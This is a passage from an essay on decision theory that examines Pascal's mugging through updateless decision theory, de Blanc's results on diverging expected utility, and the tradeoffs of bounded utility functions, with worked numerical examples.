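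This doesn't allow Pascal to ignore small probabilities in general. The mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out at any of a vast number of instants, each with a minute probability. Pascal can't dismiss these possibilities, because stepping away makes all of them less likely and nothing offsets that benefit, so he takes several steps back.

The difficulty is that the match must be extremely close. For an offer of 10^18 days in return for a wallet worth 1 util, the two probabilities of getting the reward must differ by less than 10^-18. If the mugger's chance of delivering is 10^-16, the probabilities must agree to within 1%, and every tenfold increase in the offer requires a match ten times closer. Yudkowsky objected to exact cancellation in 2007, and in his reply to Kindly he added that the hypotheses would have to keep cancelling as new evidence came in. Hiller and Hasan argue that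 Pascal has no reason to expect more from one side than the other. They add that a being with such powers would hardly bother with a wallet, so the mugger's request is evidence against his story. But their stranger concedes that if the two sides turned out to be unequal, maybe Pascal should take the offer.

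## What updateless choice and bounded utility add

Someone with a policy of refusing may still give in when he meets the mugger, and a mugger who can name any stake can make even a policy of paying look better than a policy of refusing. Updateless decision theory deals with the first problem and a bounded utility function with the second.

### Choosing a policy and then following it

Wei Dai proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post from 2009. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, a short reference entry, credits Vladimir Nesov as co-inventor. On the usual view, an agent updates its beliefs on what it has seen and then picks the act with the highest expected utility. An updateless agent leaves out the first step and gives every possible policy a score. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, slightly simplified, the score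 of a policy f is

EU(f) = the sum, over every possible history E, of P(f, E) × U(E)

Here P(f, E) is the prior probability that history E occurs if the agent follows policy f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent finds the policy with the highest score and takes the action it prescribes for the present situation.

Dai's first example is "counterfactual mugging", which has little in common with Pascal's mugging except the name. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent who starts with $100 and whose policy is to pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent who refuses keeps $100 either way. So an updateless agent pays even after seeing the coin land heads, even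 though paying can then only lose it money.

UDT therefore recommends refusing blackmailers only because that policy scores better when they can predict the response. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer who deploys a computer virus and demands money. He attacks only agents who would pay, so the best policy is to refuse, and a UDT agent follows it even if the virus appears.

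In the example of the photographs, an updateless agent scores a policy of paying at −20 and a policy of refusing at −5, so it refuses when a stranger makes his demand. Paying this one stranger would cost 1 unit and save 5, but UDT evaluates only the policy. Parfit's threat-ignorer was in danger of reconsidering at the last moment. An updateless agent who reconsiders repeats the same calculation from the same prior and gets the same answer, so it needs no contract or drug to keep it from paying.

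He will sometimes lose a great deal by doing this. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which sets out a closely related theory, describes an agent called Fiona who faces a blackmailer with a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting that she will pay. If the blackmailer makes that mistake, Fiona gets the letter, knows that he has misjudged her, and still refuses. Suppose he wants $1,000 and exposure would cost her $1,000,000. Refusers then lose $900 on average, while payers, whom he always blackmails, lose $1,000. Fiona's policy is better on average, but once she has the letter, refusing costs her $1,000,000 when she could have paid $1,000.

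Parfit would call that irrational, even if it was sensible to become someone who does it. A recent proposal avoids this dispute by treating these theories as theories of commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that Fiona should bind herself beforehand to refuse, if she can. So she might now make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to bind herself to do. Her choices would be the same as before, and nobody would have to claim that refusing is rational once the letter has arrived. But on this reading the old worry returns for human beings, because whether someone can keep such a commitment with a million dollars at stake depends on their psychology.

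### Honest muggers still count

Fiona's policy depends on the stakes. If exposure would cost her $2,000,000, refusers lose $1,800 on average, so an updateless agent pays. This follows from the policy inequality, with 0.0009 as the chance of harm to a refuser. Arbital credits updateless theories only with resisting "simple forms of blackmail". Pascal's mugging isn't simple in this sense, because the mugger sets the stakes.

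When an updateless agent chooses a policy, it considers every history to which its prior gives some probability, and in a few of these the mugger is honest. If its utility function is unbounded, those few histories can outweigh all the others. UDT can then select a policy of paying, as Russell's Pascal planned to do, and the agent will follow it as reliably as Fiona follows her policy of refusing.

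UDT can make matters worse. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an agent whose prior gave it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, where lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent finds itself on Earth, meets Omega, and turns down the counterfactual mugging for the sake of the lizards' reward. An ordinary agent would stop caring about the lizards once it learned it was on Earth, but an updateless agent still gives Lizard World its original 50% weight.

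Fifty percent is implausibly high, but the exact probability hardly matters if utility is unbounded. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior gives some probability to many different lizards. If one of them would reward handing over wallets on Earth with enough happy days, the agent should hand over its wallet even if nobody asks for it.

### The cost of ignoring information

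Fixing a policy too early can be a mistake even when the stakes are modest. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who plans to watch his opponent and then respond sensibly is easy to exploit, because the opponent can keep going. He does better to commit to driving straight before he learns anything about his opponent, but if both drivers reason this way, they crash.

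A mugger can reason this way too. He might commit to carrying out every threat, whatever his targets do, hoping they will learn of it and give in. If his target has already committed to refusing, the harm happens and neither gets what he wanted. Committing to refuse works best against muggers who haven't already made a commitment.

Defenders of UDT reply that an updateless agent can still respond to what it learns. For example, its policy can be to refuse unless the mugger blows up the moon. That is true, but the agent must decide in advance which evidence will change its behaviour, using a prior it formed when it knew least. No rule for making this decision works well for every prior. If the agent lets too much evidence count, others can exploit it by supplying that evidence, and if it lets too little count, it may keep acting on a mistake indefinitely.

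*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* gives an example of the second error. Omega asks every week for another $100, always based on the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so it keeps paying forever for winnings it would have received only if the coin had landed the other way. The essay argues that an agent should be able to revise its prior as it works out which prior it ought to have had. That might eventually free it from Omega and the lizards, but how much to revise, and when, remains an open problem.

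### When no policy has an expected utility

The calculations so far have assumed that each policy has an expected utility. This may be false for an agent with an unbounded utility function and a broad enough prior.

A rough argument in *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* shows why. For any number m, one hypothesis is that the universe is a computer program that has all your past observations written into it and will next simulate m^^^m long, happy lives. Each such hypothesis fits your observations perfectly. Under Solomonoff induction, the program needs a huge but fixed number of bits, plus about log m bits to specify m, so its prior probability is a tiny constant divided by m. If utility is proportional to the number of happy lives, each value of m adds that constant times (m^^^m)/m to the expected utility. These terms soon become enormous and keep growing, so the sum has no finite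 value.

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, had already proved a more general result for an agent choosing an input to an unknown environment. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded. Two years later, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to whole policies. The later proof makes three assumptions:

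- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, and some computable function sets a positive floor under those probabilities. Solomonoff's prior meets this condition.
- Utility depends only on the sequence of things the agent perceives.
- Utility is "computably unbounded", which roughly means that for any level of utility, a program can find a finite run of perceptions that guarantees at least that much.

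The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs produces. B grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function infinitely often, including the one that limits how quickly the probabilities can shrink. Infinitely many environments therefore have a utility times probability of at least 1. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, it is always undefined.

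Under these assumptions, an agent can't follow UDT by choosing the policy with the highest score, because neither paying every mugger nor refusing them all has a usable score. Subtracting one policy from the other doesn't make the troublesome terms cancel, since some environments give their vast rewards only to people who pay and others only to people who refuse, and the same construction produces both kinds. The earlier finding that a policy of paying wins at high enough stakes depended on counting only the mugger's story. When every computable story is included, neither policy wins. This result doesn't support refusing, since it also leaves the agent with no reason to look before crossing the road.

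De Blanc considered the second assumption the most questionable philosophically. It is like supposing that a man cares about his perception of his family and not about his family. Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 victims would die where the target can't see them, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to someone who cares about the victims for their own sake. The argument about simulated lives does apply to such a person, although it is much less rigorous.

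One could also avoid the problem by giving some computable environments zero probability, or by using certain utility functions that no program can compute. De Blanc thought the simplest approach might be to use a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utilities converge.

### Putting a limit on utility

One such function is

u(x) = M(1 − e^(−x/M))

where x is the amount of some good, such as days of happy life, e is about 2.718, and M is the limit. While x is small compared with M, utility is almost equal to x. If M is 10^15, a thousand happy days are worth 1,000 utils, less about half a billionth of a util. As x grows, each extra day adds less, and u(x) approaches M without reaching it.

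In Bostrom's story, Pascal assigns a probability of 10^-16 to the mugger keeping his promise and values his own wallet at 1 util. If utility is bounded at M, no promise can be worth more than 10^-16 × M to him. When M is below 10^16, that maximum is less than 1 util, so Pascal can refuse any offer without hearing its size. With M at 10^15, for example, the 1,000 quadrillion days he gave up his wallet for have an expected value of a tenth of a util. But if M is 10^17, he should accept any promise of more than about 1.05 × 10^16 days.

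Yudkowsky's mugger threatens a loss, so the function needs a lower limit as well. The natural choice is a mirror image, in which losing x has a utility of −M(1 − e^(−x/M)). The deaths of 3^^^^3 people then count for no more than M.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post from October 2025, defends bounded utility partly because it works where refusing to give in to threats does not. Its author knows of no good way to deal with beings who simply want to mug people, rather than use threats to get something else. The post also relies on a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that an agent with an unbounded utility function will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

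In a simplified version of McGee's bets, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and counts the tosses. The first bet loses 1 util if the count is one and wins 3 if it is two. The second loses 4 if the count is two and wins 9 if it is three, and the third loses 10 if it is three and wins 21 if it is four. Each count is half as likely as the one before, so every bet is slightly favourable. But an agent who takes them all loses exactly 1 util, whatever the count. If the count is three, for example, he wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third. The stakes have to more than double each time, which a bounded utility function eventually rules out.

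The post concedes that its argument is less than satisfying because nobody can make infinitely many bets. One commenter compared the argument to adding up −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 and so on, where grouping the terms differently gives different answers. Mathematicians conclude that some series don't converge, not that there is a largest number. Another commenter suggested keeping utility unbounded and requiring only that expected utilities be finite. If each planet is worth 1 util and the probability of exactly n planets is 2^-n, utility is unbounded but its expected value is 2. The author replied that this requires a strange prior that penalizes large numbers, which Yudkowsky had argued against in 2007.

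The author's most persuasive reason for thinking utility is bounded comes from introspection. When the author imagines a utopia, further improvements seem to matter less and less, as if approaching an optimum. Someone who only wanted paperclips, by contrast, would always see more of them as an improvement. The argument will do little to persuade people whose values feel more like that.

### What the limit costs

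An agent with this function is nearly indifferent between vast goods. Suppose x counts happy lives, and the agent can have 10M lives for certain or gamble on 1,000M, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending up with none. The agent turns down the gamble, despite the small risk and the chance of a hundred times as many lives, because 10M lives already provide more than 99.99% of the possible utility.

The same indifference can make the agent ruthless. If 40 times M people are alive, killing half of them lowers utility by only about two billionths of M. The agent would kill them to avert a 1-in-100-million chance of everyone dying. An agent who counted every life equally would not come close to doing this.

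A talk at the Australian National University identified a conflict with "ex ante Pareto", the principle that a prospect is better if it is better for each person in expectation. The conflict arises for anyone who measures an outcome's goodness by total well-being and then applies a bounded utility function to that total. Suppose M is a million and there are a million people. Each can have 1 unit of well-being for certain, or one coin toss can decide for everyone, giving each person 2.1 units on heads and nothing on tails. The toss gives each person 1.05 units on average, but an agent choosing for them with this utility function still refuses it, because the certain outcome has a utility of about 632,000 and the toss has an expected utility of only about 439,000.

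Bounded utility also faces the "Egyptology objection". If utility depends on all the good there has ever been, then how well the ancient Egyptians lived affects how near we are to the limit, and might therefore affect our choices today. The formula above avoids this problem for gains, because any amount of past good shrinks all later differences in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. But no function with both an upper and a lower limit can avoid the problem everywhere.

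Measuring everything from the present moment avoids the Egypt problem but may cause others. In the discussion of *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain*, a commenter described someone who values each new lottery ticket without counting the ones he already holds. He buys a hundred tickets one at a time, then values the whole bundle at once. He finds it is worth less than a dollar to him and sells it for a dollar, which puts him back where he started. The commenter wasn't sure the example was free of mistakes.

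Finally, someone has to choose the bound M. A commenter on *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* objected that the limits are arbitrary and that Pascal's mugging "will still work perfectly well" if they are wide enough. At M = 10^30, a 10^-16 chance of the worst possible harm carries an expected loss of 10^14 utils, so the agent pays. A critic of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argued that a limit low enough to affect practical decisions looks like a failure to care about large numbers, while a limit on the scale of 3^^^^3 makes no practical difference. The author put the limit far above anything he or she hopes humanity will achieve, though not wildly far above it.

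Doubt about the limit M can have the same effect as a high limit. If an agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that M should be 10^30, and averages over the possibilities on a single scale, its effective limit is at least 10^24. An agent that sets M at 10^15 to be safe from muggers therefore has to be extremely sure that M should not be much higher.

### The range in which precommitment matters

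With a bounded utility function, a policy of refusing can sometimes have higher expected utility even when the single-case calculation favors paying. Suppose, for illustration, that a mugger threatens the worst harm he can think of. Someone who always refuses meets one mugger and faces a 10^-16 chance of that harm. Someone who always pays meets 20 muggers and loses 1 util to each, but has no chance of suffering the harm.

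| Limit on the harm | Expected harm from refusing | Single-case calculation | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 0.1 | refuse | refuse |
| 10^17 | 10 | pay | refuse |
| 10^18 | 100 | pay | pay |

In the middle row, the expected harm of 10 utils is more than the price of one payment but less than the 20 utils that a policy of refusing saves. Someone who decides case by case will pay, and his reputation for paying will attract the other muggers. He needs UDT, or some other way of holding to his policy, to refuse. With a utility limit of 10^15 he would refuse even when deciding case by case, and with a limit of 10^18 the best policy is to pay.

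The range runs from 10^16 to 2 × 10^17, and its width depends on deterrence. If payers could expect muggers to keep coming until the payers had lost a million utils, the upper end would rise to 10^22. If refusing deterred nobody, a refuser would face as many muggers as a payer, each with the same chance of doing harm, and there would be no range.

It is also hard to know whether one is inside this range. With 20 payments at stake, the top is only 20 times the bottom, and both ends move with the probability that the mugger is honest. Russell's Pascal typically misjudges that probability by a factor of a thousand.
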